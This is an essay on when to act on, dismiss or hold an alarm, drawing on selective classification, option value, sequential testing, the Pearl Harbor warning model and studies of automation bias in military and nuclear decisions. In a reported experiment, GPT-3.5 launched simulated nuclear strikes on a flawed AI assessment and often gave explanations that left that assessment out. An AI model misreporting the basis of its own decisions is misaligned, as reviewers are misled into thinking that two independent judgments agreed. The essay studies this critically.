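Their experiments show why calibration alone is a weak remedy. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling made the scores more accurate as probabilities but hardly changed their order, so the classifier abstained on almost the same images. Averaging five separately trained networks changed the order and closed more of the gap than any other method they tried.

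Rabanser and Papernot tested changed inputs using photographs with increasing noise, blur and other damage, as well as tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the damage increased, the classifier abstained just as often but on the wrong images, so its accuracy at the same coverage fell further below the ideal. They recommend pairing abstention with a check for changed inputs or a more robust way of ranking answers.

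Better scoring can't remove the gap in ambiguous cases. In a small test on Gemma 3, a Google language model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of exam questions and 0.316 on the most ambiguous quarter. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was an ambiguous case until its track showed where it was heading.

### Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model can abstain in words, by replying that it doesn't know or that the question leaves something out. The evidence so far suggests that models do this too rarely. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reviews tests from 2018 to 2025 and reports that they consistently found models giving confident answers without enough evidence. Models newer than those tested may do better.

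AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), subtitled *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*, is a common test of abstention. It draws on 20 datasets, from school mathematics to conversations with patients. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 questions, of which 44.7% had no answer, often because a necessary fact was missing. Because the rest could be answered, a model could not score well by always declining.

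*Load-Bearing Context* compares a solvable language puzzle with a copy that is missing one of the examples needed to solve it. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a model that answers both with equal confidence is probably not checking whether it has enough information.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason more efficiently makes them better at abstaining when a task leaves out information. Longer reasoning may make them worse at it, possibly because a model with plenty of room to reason fills the gap with an assumption and then treats it as a fact.

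The reason for abstaining matters too, because it determines what should happen next. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between questions that nobody could answer with the data given and questions that a particular model cannot answer. A bare "I don't know" could mean either. If an alarm report is missing a radar reading, someone should get the reading. If the reading is there but the model can't interpret it, the report should go to a person or a better model.

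### What happens after the classifier abstains

A classifier's abstention does not by itself stop a payment or a missile launch. Rabanser and Papernot note that their framework does not control what happens to the cases a classifier abstains on, and they recommend writing down the fallback policy. They also warn that an institution could deliberately abstain on people it does not want to serve. A bank could do this by sending certain customers' payments to indefinite review.

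If the system releases the money whenever the classifier abstains, a fraudster can succeed by making a scam confusing enough to prevent a verdict, without making it look genuine.

A drastic default is worse, because abstaining can then trigger the action it was meant to prevent. Suppose a system launches missiles unless the classifier outputs "not real", and its designers use the costs from the earlier table in which a false alarm is far costlier. They set the cost of abstaining at 1, which assumes that a person will always step in. An alarm with a 27% chance of being real then falls in the range for abstaining, so the system launches. Without the option to abstain, the classifier would have output "not real", as it would for any probability below 99.5%, and the system would not have launched.

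The mistake is in the loss assigned to abstaining. With this default, abstaining on the 27% alarm has an expected loss of 730, because there is a 73% chance of an unprovoked launch, compared with 1.35 for dismissing the alarm.

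## When waiting is worth more than acting

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, but a pause can also provide evidence that changes the decision. Economists worked out how to value such evidence in the 1970s, while studying decisions to build on land that nobody could restore afterwards. To apply their idea to an alarm, a designer also needs to know how much loss the pause would cause and how likely it is that the chance to respond will pass before the pause ends.

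### What an irreversible act gives up

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when to develop land if the development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. Suppose a planner could clear a forest for a farm worth 60 now and 60 later (these figures are invented). The forest is worth 20 now. Later it will be worth 150 if its plants turn out to contain a useful drug and 10 if they don't, with equal probability.

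Clearing the forest now yields 120. Preserving it permanently yields 20 now and an average of 80 later, or 100 in total. If the planner must choose between these today, clearing is worth 20 more.

But she could leave the forest standing for now and find out about the plants. She would then keep the forest if it was worth 150 and clear it for 60 if it wasn't, which averages 105. With the 20 from the first period, waiting yields 125. Being able to act on what she learns is worth 25 to her, because it raises the average from 80 to 105. Clearing the forest now gives up that 25, which turns the apparent gain of 20 into a loss of 5.

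Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, calls the 25 the *option value*:

option value = average of the better choice in each case − the better of the two averages

It can't be negative, because the planner is free to ignore the news. Waiting can still be a mistake, since in this example she gives up 60 of farm income in the first period and gets only 20 from the forest in return. (The OECD's *Quasi-option value* reserves its title for the 5, which is the gain over the best choice available without waiting.)

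Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result in the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain value with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, did this. For business investment, Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that an investor should go ahead only when deferring the project costs more than the expected value of what the investor would learn by waiting.

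Option value isn't always large. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to other countries. It mattered a great deal in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, where the implied cost of giving up a year in which to learn more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement.

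The forest example also overstates the case for delay, because both the forest and the chance to farm it will still be there next year. The OECD contrasts this with global warming, where acting and waiting both cause irreversible losses. Governments can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, but the planet keeps warming while they wait. When an alarm warns of an attack or a fraud, acting and waiting can both cause irreversible losses too.

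### A rule for three choices

Suppose someone has to act on an alarm, dismiss it or hold. Five quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the threat is real.
- *F* is the loss from acting on a false alarm.
- *M* is the loss from a miss.
- *h* is the cost of the hold itself.
- *d* is the chance that holding forfeits the response, if the threat is real.

Assume for the moment that the hold always reveals the truth. The expected losses are then:

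- acting: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- dismissing: *p* × *M*
- holding: *h* + *p* × *d* × *M*

A hold always costs *h*. If the threat is real, there is also a chance *d* that the response expires before anyone can use it, which has the same result as a miss. Comparing the third line with each of the others gives the range in which the hold is best:

*h* / ((1 − *d*) × *M*) < *p* < (*F* − *h*) / (*F* + *d* × *M*)

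When *d* is zero, these limits are Chow's thresholds with the loss from holding in place of the loss from abstaining. A bank that hasn't yet released the money is close to this case.

In this example, *F* and *M* are each 1,000 and *h* is 1. Without the option to hold, the decision-maker should act whenever the threat is more likely real than not. The table shows what the option to hold adds.

| Chance that holding forfeits the response | The hold is best between |
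|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% and 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% and 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% and 67% |
| 0.9 | 1% and 53% |
| 0.99 | 10% and 50.2% |

The range finally disappears when *d* reaches 0.998.

As *d* rises, the upper limit drops much sooner than the lower one rises, at least in percentage points, so a risky hold is mainly a substitute for dismissing alarms. With a *d* of 0.9, the hold loses the response to nine real threats in ten, yet it is still the best reply to an alarm with a 2% chance of being real, because the decision-maker would otherwise dismiss the alarm and lose the response to every real threat. If the chance is 30%, holding has an expected loss of 271, against 300 for dismissing and 700 for acting. At 70%, the expected loss is 631 for holding and only 300 for acting, so somebody who holds out of caution more than doubles it.

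This depends on the two errors being equally bad. Suppose acting on a false alarm is 100 times worse than a miss, so that *F* is 100,000. Without a hold, the decision-maker should act only above a probability of 99.0%. With a hold and a *d* of 0.9, that threshold rises to 99.1%. The response is as likely to expire as before, but that is a weak reason to act when acting wrongly would do so much more harm.

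Some holds cause a larger immediate loss because they include a step to protect the response, as getting bombers off the runway did. At a probability of 1%, waiting without such a step, with a *d* of 0.9, has an expected loss of 10, the same as dismissing the alarm. If a protective step triples the immediate loss to 3 but cuts *d* to 0.1, the expected loss falls to 4.

*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle of accepting a loss to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. This fits the bank case well, but when a missile is in flight, the sacrifice has to go toward protection instead.

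### When the check can be wrong

Few checks reveal the truth every time. Let *s* be the chance that the check confirms a real threat and *f* the chance that it wrongly confirms a false alarm. The decision-maker acts after a confirmation and dismisses the alarm otherwise. The hold now stops a real threat only if the check confirms it and the response survives, which has a probability of *s* × (1 − *d*). Its expected loss is:

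*h* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* + *p* × *M* × (1 − *s* × (1 − *d*))

and the limits become:

- lower: (*h* + *f* × *F*) / (*f* × *F* + *s* × (1 − *d*) × *M*)
- upper: ((1 − *f*) × *F* − *h*) / ((1 − *f*) × *F* + (1 − *s* × (1 − *d*)) × *M*)

With *F* and *M* still at 1,000, *h* at 1 and *d* at 0.1, suppose the check confirms 95% of real threats and 1% of false alarms. The hold is then the best choice when the probability that the threat is real is between about 1.3% and 87%. With a perfect check, the range was 0.11% to 91%.

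The upper limit hardly moves, but the lower one is more than eleven times as high, almost entirely because of false confirmations. When an alarm is very unlikely to be true, wrongly confirming 1% of false alarms adds an expected loss of almost 10, nearly ten times the loss from the hold. Missing 5% of real threats would, on its own, raise the lower limit only to 0.12%. For rare events, designers should first reduce the check's false confirmations, much as Axelsson concluded for the alarms themselves.

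Doctors use nearly the same rule. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews Pauker and Kassirer's method for choosing whether to do nothing, test the patient or start treatment. Their formulas match the ones above if the test is free and harmless and the treatment can wait. The test can't change the doctor's decision when the probability of tuberculosis is below a lower limit, because the disease would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result. The same is true above an upper limit, where the disease would be too likely to leave untreated even after a negative result. The paper adds that a costly or harmful test may not be worth doing even when the probability is slightly inside these limits.

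The figures below are for inpatients who have HIV and may have tuberculosis outside the brain. They come from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases.

| Patient | Treat, if no test is available | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | above 79.6% | 8.2% to 97% |
| Unstable | above 3.4% | 0.08% to 23% |

Both rows assume the same test. An unstable patient could die before anyone noticed a mistake, so doctors treat on much weaker evidence. For an unstable patient with possible tuberculous meningitis, every threshold was zero and the doctors treated at once.

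De Rooij and colleagues also found that most doctors said they wouldn't treat below a probability of disease somewhere between 20% and 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors weigh a death they cause more heavily than a death they allow. In a study in Rwanda, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. The formula can't settle whether weighing deaths this way is a bias or a defensible moral view, but anyone who sets *F* and *M* for an alarm has to take a position on it.

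The rule for a single check can also undervalue waiting. In the earlier missile example, agreement from a second, independent sensor raised the chance of a real attack from one in 2,700 to about 27%. If *F* and *M* are equal, that is still too low to justify a response, so the formula assigns the check no value. But the check is still useful, because a 27% chance of an attack is a strong reason to make a third check.

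### How long to keep gathering evidence

During the Second World War, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard method was to fix the number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000, and count each design's wins at the end. A navy captain called this wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred rounds. Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not find a better rule, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald.

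Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, keeps adding cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each error to accept. The running total is a likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and changes with each new piece of evidence. The investigator stops when it crosses one of two limits, which are approximately:

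- upper: (1 − accepted miss rate) / accepted false confirmation rate
- lower: accepted miss rate / (1 − accepted false confirmation rate)

Suppose an officer accepts a 5% chance of missing a real threat and a 0.1% chance of confirming a false one, and each check is right ten times in eleven. A result that indicates a real threat multiplies the total by 10, and the opposite result divides it by 10. The officer acts once the total passes the upper limit of 950, which happens when confirmations lead by three, and dismisses the alarm once it falls below the lower limit of about 0.05, which happens when denials lead by two. On average, the officer needs 2.4 checks for a false alarm and 3.6 for a real threat. A plan with a fixed number of checks would need eight to make as few errors of both kinds.

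Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that the sequential test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates at least as low, whichever of the two possibilities is true.

The investigator can also start from losses instead of accepted error rates. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied this version, 25 years before Arrow's paper with Fisher on the preservation of land. At each stage the decision-maker either stops and acts or pays for another observation. In the notation used here, if one more observation costs *c*, the lowest expected loss at probability *p* is:

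*J*(*p*) = the smallest of *p* × *M*, (1 − *p*) × *F*, and *c* + the average of *J*(*p*′)

Here *p*′ is the probability after the next observation, which could raise or lower it. *J* appears on both sides of the equation because the decision-maker faces the same three choices after that observation. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for *J* and recalculating it until it stops changing. The solution is again a pair of limits on *p*, and the decision-maker keeps checking while *p* is between them.

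QuantEcon gives an example in which either mistake carries a loss of 25 and each observation adds a loss of 1.25. In 500 simulated runs, the decision-maker took about 6.6 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the loss per observation led to quicker decisions and more mistakes. Deciding sooner was still the best policy, because the observations needed to avoid the extra mistakes would have added more loss than the mistakes did.

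The version based on losses also accounts for the base rate, which Wald's error limits leave out. Three net confirmations in the officer's example give a likelihood ratio of 1,000. For a missile alarm where the chance of an attack starts at one in 2,700, this again raises the chance to only 27%. A fourth confirmation would raise it to 79%.

Real alarms break two of the test's assumptions. The first is that each observation is new evidence. In June 1980, one faulty chip had corrupted the screens at the command posts, so checking another screen would have added very little. The second is that there is no deadline. When a response can expire, each further check raises *d* as well as adding *c*, and the two limits should move towards each other until no range for waiting remains at the last moment. The decision-maker should then act if *p* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*), which is 50% when the two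 errors are equally bad, and dismiss the alarm otherwise.

### Pearl Harbor as a warning problem

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applies this kind of reasoning to the days before the Japanese attack of 7 December 1941. It models an analyst in the US Navy's War Plans Division. Every twelve hours from 27 November, she either issues an alert for one of six possible targets of the Japanese aircraft carriers or waits for more evidence.

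They estimated her starting beliefs from American documents of the time. The chance that the carriers' next target was Oahu, where Pearl Harbor is, was 6.2%. It rose to 9.5% after news that talks between the two countries had broken down and that two Japanese task forces were forming. The chance for Manila Bay in the Philippines rose from 55% to 86%.

The model divides the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance the carriers could cover in a day at 27 knots. In each half-day the carriers probably move closer to their target. They might also stay put, with a chance of 5% if their orders are urgent and 40% if they are not. The analyst begins by believing that they are in port at Sasebo, in Japan, because an American listening station had reported them in that area on 26 November. (They were in fact leaving the Kuril Islands for Hawaii.)

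After that, the Americans picked up no more radio signals that they could attribute to the carriers. The Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat it as evidence about where the ships might be:

| Location of the carriers | Chance of radio silence in a half-day |
|---|---|
| Home waters, or open ocean away from any target | 80% |
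| Near a likely target | 50% |
| Near China or the Japanese-held Mandate Islands | 20% |

These figures apply if at least one of the two American listening stations was working. If neither was, silence says nothing about location.

A single half-day of silence is weak evidence, because it is only 1.6 times as likely if the carriers are in open ocean as if they are near a target. But the silence continued, and carriers with urgent orders for Manila Bay should soon have been near the Philippines. Each quiet period therefore made urgent orders less likely, and made it more likely that the carriers were going to Manila Bay without hurrying or crossing the open ocean towards Oahu.

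The last inputs are losses and deadlines. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unwarned attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001. An alert needed two days to be useful, since the fleet had to put to sea or prepare its defences. They discounted all losses by 1.5% a day because American commanders expected to be better prepared if war came later. The discount gives the analyst a reason not to raise the alert too early.

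With these inputs, the model produces an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, even though an attack there never looked likely. The probability on 2 December was too small to show on their graph, and by 6 December the chance of an attack on Oahu within the next week was still only 2.5%. Manila Bay remained a much more likely target.

The alert makes sense because an unwarned attack is 100,000 times as harmful as an alert. Under the three-choice rule, if the protective step works, it is justified at any probability of attack above one in 100,000. The same probability would come nowhere near justifying a pre-emptive attack on Japan. Because a low probability can justify a low-harm protective step without justifying an irreversible one, an analyst who warns only about the most likely target will give the wrong warning.

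However, nobody in 1941 wrote down such a ratio. Blum and Paté-Cornell searched the records and say that their costs rest only on "the authors' sense of history". They also knew that the attack had happened, which makes it hard to choose costs impartially. If an unwarned attack had been only 100 times as bad as an alert, the simple rule would have required a probability of 1%. Even on 5 December, the model's probability of an attack on Oahu within four days was only about half that. In their tests, the result depended more on the losses from an attack than on the cost of an alert or the time it needed.

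The model also assumes that the crisis will come eventually. As Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge, "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature". This was a fair assumption in late 1941, when American leaders thought war with Japan inevitable. It would be a poor one for most missile alarms, where no attack may ever come, and it makes early alerts look better than they are. A realistic estimate of the harm from false alerts would also include the loss of trust after each one, as happened with the guards at Y-12.

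The model also cannot show the analyst that her starting beliefs are wrong. With the beliefs taken from the documents, the chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December was 71%. If she had considered every target equally likely, it would have been 16%. The calculation required about 14,000 probabilities, most of them generated by simple rules, and it could only warn of crises that somebody had already imagined. Its best use may be to make an analyst state her assumptions and to show her which unlikely events still deserve an easy precaution.

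### When delay is worth nothing

Waiting teaches nothing if no new evidence will arrive. Fisher and the OECD both make the prospect of new evidence a condition of option value. If a bank can't reach the customer and nobody else knows anything about the payment, holding it for another day delays the payment without teaching the bank anything. But the analyst has to consider whether a lack of signals is itself evidence. In the Pearl Harbor model it was, because some explanations of the carriers' behaviour made radio silence more likely than others did.

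New evidence is also useless if it can't change the decision. The probability may already be so high or low that no available result could move it across the threshold, as with the unstable meningitis patient. A check may also be too weak to do so, unless several such checks together could be strong enough. Sometimes an institution's rules fix the decision in advance. If a bank refuses every payment above a certain fraud score, whatever the customer says, phoning her first only delays the refusal.

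Finally, the response may expire before the evidence arrives. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* distinguishes a delay that gradually reduces the benefits of acting from one that misses a "window of opportunity" altogether. In the three-choice rule with a perfect check, no probability justifies a hold once:

*h* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *F* × *M* / (*F* + *M*)

The value of a delay depends mainly on whether it can last until the evidence arrives. An investigation that takes five business days is no use to a bank that can hold a payment for only four. *d* also usually grows during a hold, so a ten-minute delay may be well worth having even if extending it by another ten minutes is not. For nuclear weapons, how fast *d* grows depends largely on whether the forces and their commanders would survive an attack.

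An approaching deadline does not by itself make the alarm more likely to be true. Once waiting is useless, the decision-maker must choose between acting and dismissing the alarm. She should act only if the probability that the alarm is real is above *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from acting on a false alarm and *M* is the harm from dismissing a real one. If *F* is 100 times *M*, she should still dismiss any alarm with less than a 99% chance of being real.

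## What people do with the time a delay buys

A hold is useful only if somebody finds out whether the alarm is true before the hold ends. The formulas above use fixed error rates for this check, but a person usually does the checking, often starting from the same output that raised the alarm. Her error rate depends on what she can see, whether she forms her own view, and whether the procedure lets her express doubt.

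### A ship and a school

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had falsely stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Lillis and Cohen's sources, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked into the report and discovered where the claim had come from.

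The sources are anonymous, and CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. One source's statement that the report "almost started a war" is hard to judge from outside.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. An officer who saw a chatbot's answer might have asked to see the manifest, but a standard report gave officers little reason to. Rereading the report would not have exposed the error. The time before the operation helped because officials used it to check the source. Their reason for checking isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a procedure caught the mistake or the military was lucky.

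A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: somebody missed an analyst's note that the building was a school, and the military's systems did not share information with each other. Critics at a hearing in September warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Speed may well have contributed, but a longer review would have prevented this strike only if the reviewers had found the note.

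Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, shows the limits of such promises with the ship case, in which people made the decisions using false information. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in what they know.

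### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's output more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to do nothing because no alarm has appeared. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes the second mistake among people who review the safety of nuclear plants and similar systems. They may take the lack of an alarm as evidence that all is well when there is a problem the AI can't detect. Stein thinks that the risk grows when reviewers routinely see the AI's output before forming their own judgement, and that they are unlikely to notice the change in themselves.

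One experiment, from an undergraduate thesis, put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had 105 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

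Some participants also received a risk assessment that they believed came from a military AI. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

| What participants had seen before | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| An AI that had been reliable every time | 31.4% |
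| An AI that had made one obvious mistake | 9.1% |

Trusting the AI was a mistake for two reasons. Four successes are very little evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time would still get four in a row right about 6% of the time. The AI also used only the 25 indicators the participants already had, so its assessment was at best a second reading of the same evidence.

In a real review, this effect would change when a hold is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a check confirms 95% of real threats, holding makes one in ten responses to them too late, and missing a real threat is as bad as acting on a false alarm. If the reviewer wrongly confirms 8.8% of false alarms, a hold is better than dismissing the alarm without review only when the chance of a real threat is at least about 9%. If she wrongly confirms 31.4%, the chance has to be at least 27%.

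But the measured rates are rough. They match 3 launches among 34 people without AI and 11 among 35 with the reliable AI, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and the experiment tested the effect in only one crisis. No group had a human adviser, so participants might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague. Real officers would probably take the decision more seriously, but they would be under more stress and might have trusted the system for years.

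Participants also had only two options, launch or don't launch. They could not put forces on alert, ask for another sensor reading or wait, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if they could delay the decision.

The same experiment ran two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without the AI's assessment, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable AI's assessment, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the AI's assessment and described the indicators themselves as alarming. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The misleading explanations are a more lasting concern, because a reviewer would think that the model and the assessing AI had reached the same conclusion independently.

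The most hopeful result is that seeing the AI fail once beforehand almost eliminated the effect, so training officers on examples of the system failing is worth trying. However, the experiment tested only a false warning. Participants who had seen the AI fail might have ignored a correct warning too.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The study didn't randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introduction to an AI tool could make a reviewer perform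 worse. Several of Lillis and Cohen's sources worry that young analysts are more likely to accept chatbots' answers uncritically because they are used to them.

### Whether more time improves accuracy

Everyone in the Petrov experiment had 105 seconds, so it can't show whether a longer delay would have helped. Other experiments suggest that the benefit of a delay depends on what people do with the time.

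In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. More time made people less likely to stick to an AI's suggestion. In a second experiment, extra time and an explanation helped people most when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. This is encouraging for holds, but a hold triggered by low confidence would not start when the AI is wrong with high confidence, as classifiers often are on unfamiliar inputs.

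The timing of the AI's suggestion matters too. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an organisation that chooses by its reviewers' preferences may pick a less effective design.

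More information can also increase confidence without improving accuracy. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a patient's history in four instalments. After each, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him, on which guessing would have scored 20%. Their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

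In some experiments, more time improved accuracy, mainly by letting people think separately from the AI. More material about the same case may make people more confident without making them more accurate. None of these experiments involved trained officers or a possible attack, and most of the decisions took seconds or minutes. A reviewer with an extra ten minutes should probably write down her own estimate first, then look for evidence from outside the alarm system, because rereading the alarm may only make her more certain of a mistaken judgment.

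Stress could reduce the benefit of a delay. Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) that people in a crisis fall back on mental shortcuts and gut feeling. Organisations may also use the time AI saves for something other than checking. Some older intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

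### Accurate information can still mislead

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that warnings, images and reports will reach leaders faster than they can digest them. For example, an AI might correctly detect mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official might read this as preparation for an attack. Catching false reports would not help here, because the report is true.

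Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an invented ground war with Iran. Participants could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. The strike was supported by 31.6% of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and by 27.6% of a separate group told it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this *psychic numbing*, meaning that people hardly register additional deaths beyond a certain point.

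Seeing the two strikes side by side reduced support for the larger one to 5.1%. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, mostly for the smaller strike, which looked moderate by comparison.

The survey shows that people given accurate casualty figures may still not respond sensibly, and that the options they are offered can change what they choose. It provides less support for the argument about AI, since no AI took part and nobody was overloaded with information. The claim that AI will make these weaknesses worse is plausible but mostly a prediction. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract, goes further and suggests that AI advice may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

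If the screen people see during a hold lists five ways to strike, and the option to wait appears only in a manual, more people will probably choose a strike. Nobody seems to have tested whether clearly displaying the option to wait would lead fewer people to choose one.

### Whether the procedure allows doubt

A reviewer may have good reasons for doubt but no way to report it. Petrov reported a malfunction before he could be certain there was one. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* describes him as relying on instinct more than formal protocol. The outcome was admirable, but the protocol is worrying because another officer might have followed it. NORAD's officers were better placed in June 1980 because they could tell the other command posts that they had no confidence in the displays.

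In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the American warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". By the time senior leaders hear of an attack, others have already assessed it. This keeps the leaders from being swamped with data, but it also means they see a conclusion and little of the disagreement behind it.

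Sankaran pairs Petrov with Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising readiness in 1983 when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. Sankaran presents both as men who distrusted the data and challenged protocol. Perroots fits that description less well, because a presidential advisory board concluded that he had acted "in ignorance" of how tense the situation was, and called his decision fortunate but ill-informed. He may have made the right choice without seriously considering that the danger was real, and a procedure can't rely on that happening.

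A better form would let the reviewer answer "real", "false" or "not established", with a space for the check that would settle the matter. Like a classifier's abstention, "not established" has to lead to a step that could help resolve the question. Automatically sending the alarm to a more senior officer who sees the same screen uses up time without producing new evidence.

### An algorithm that argues the alarm is false

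Sankaran proposes giving decision-makers an algorithm that looks for reasons to think an alarm is false. It would learn from past false alarms and examine each new alarm from several angles, not just the technical data. The idea is attractive because almost everything else in a warning system is designed to detect attacks. People under pressure may also find it easier to test an explanation than to invent one.

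Narrower tools of this kind already exist or are in development. In 2024, according to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other proposals include comparing a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or looking for readings that suggest a broken sensor. These methods can also fail. For example, a new type of missile might not match any known signature.

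Suppose an alarm has a 27% chance of being real, as in the earlier example of two independent sensors. Suppose also that the algorithm finds a convincing case against 90% of false alarms and 10% of real attacks (these rates are invented).

| Result | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| The algorithm finds a convincing case against the alarm | 4% |
| It finds none | 77% |

The second row shows a danger that Sankaran's proposal doesn't address. He hopes the algorithm will reassure leaders that their course is justified. But if it finds nothing, perhaps because the fault is new, leaders could take that as justification and launch, making Stein's error of reading silence as evidence.

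The first row could be wrong too. If the algorithm finds a convincing case that the alarm is false in half of real attacks, the chance of a real attack after such a finding is 17%, not 4%. With no real attacks to test on, nobody could measure this rate. An algorithm trained only on false alarms could get a perfect record by calling every alarm false. Messmer also notes that data from a crisis may differ from the peacetime data on which an AI was trained.

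An enemy could also study how the algorithm classifies alarms as real or false. If a warning system were known to dismiss alarms that show only a few missiles, as Petrov did, an enemy could delay the response by launching five missiles first.

The safest version of such an AI would suggest specific causes that a person could check quickly, such as a test running on a connected computer or sunlight at the wrong angle for a satellite, without giving a verdict or a probability. In 1980, it might have prompted an officer to compare the outgoing messages with NORAD's own screens. A wrong suggestion would waste a minute and do little other harm, as long as the reviewer did not take a failed search as proof of an attack.

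### Alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue* sets in when people see so many false alarms that they stop examining them properly. The guards at Y-12 had it, and holds can cause it too. In the bank example, about 10,090 payments in a million are flagged, and only 90 of those are scams. A reviewer who released all the flagged payments without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. She would also finish early and get few complaints from customers, so her manager might mistake her for the best reviewer on the team.

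Doctors face the same problem with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. In a review of studies, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were probably correct, which is how doctors get into the habit of overriding alerts.

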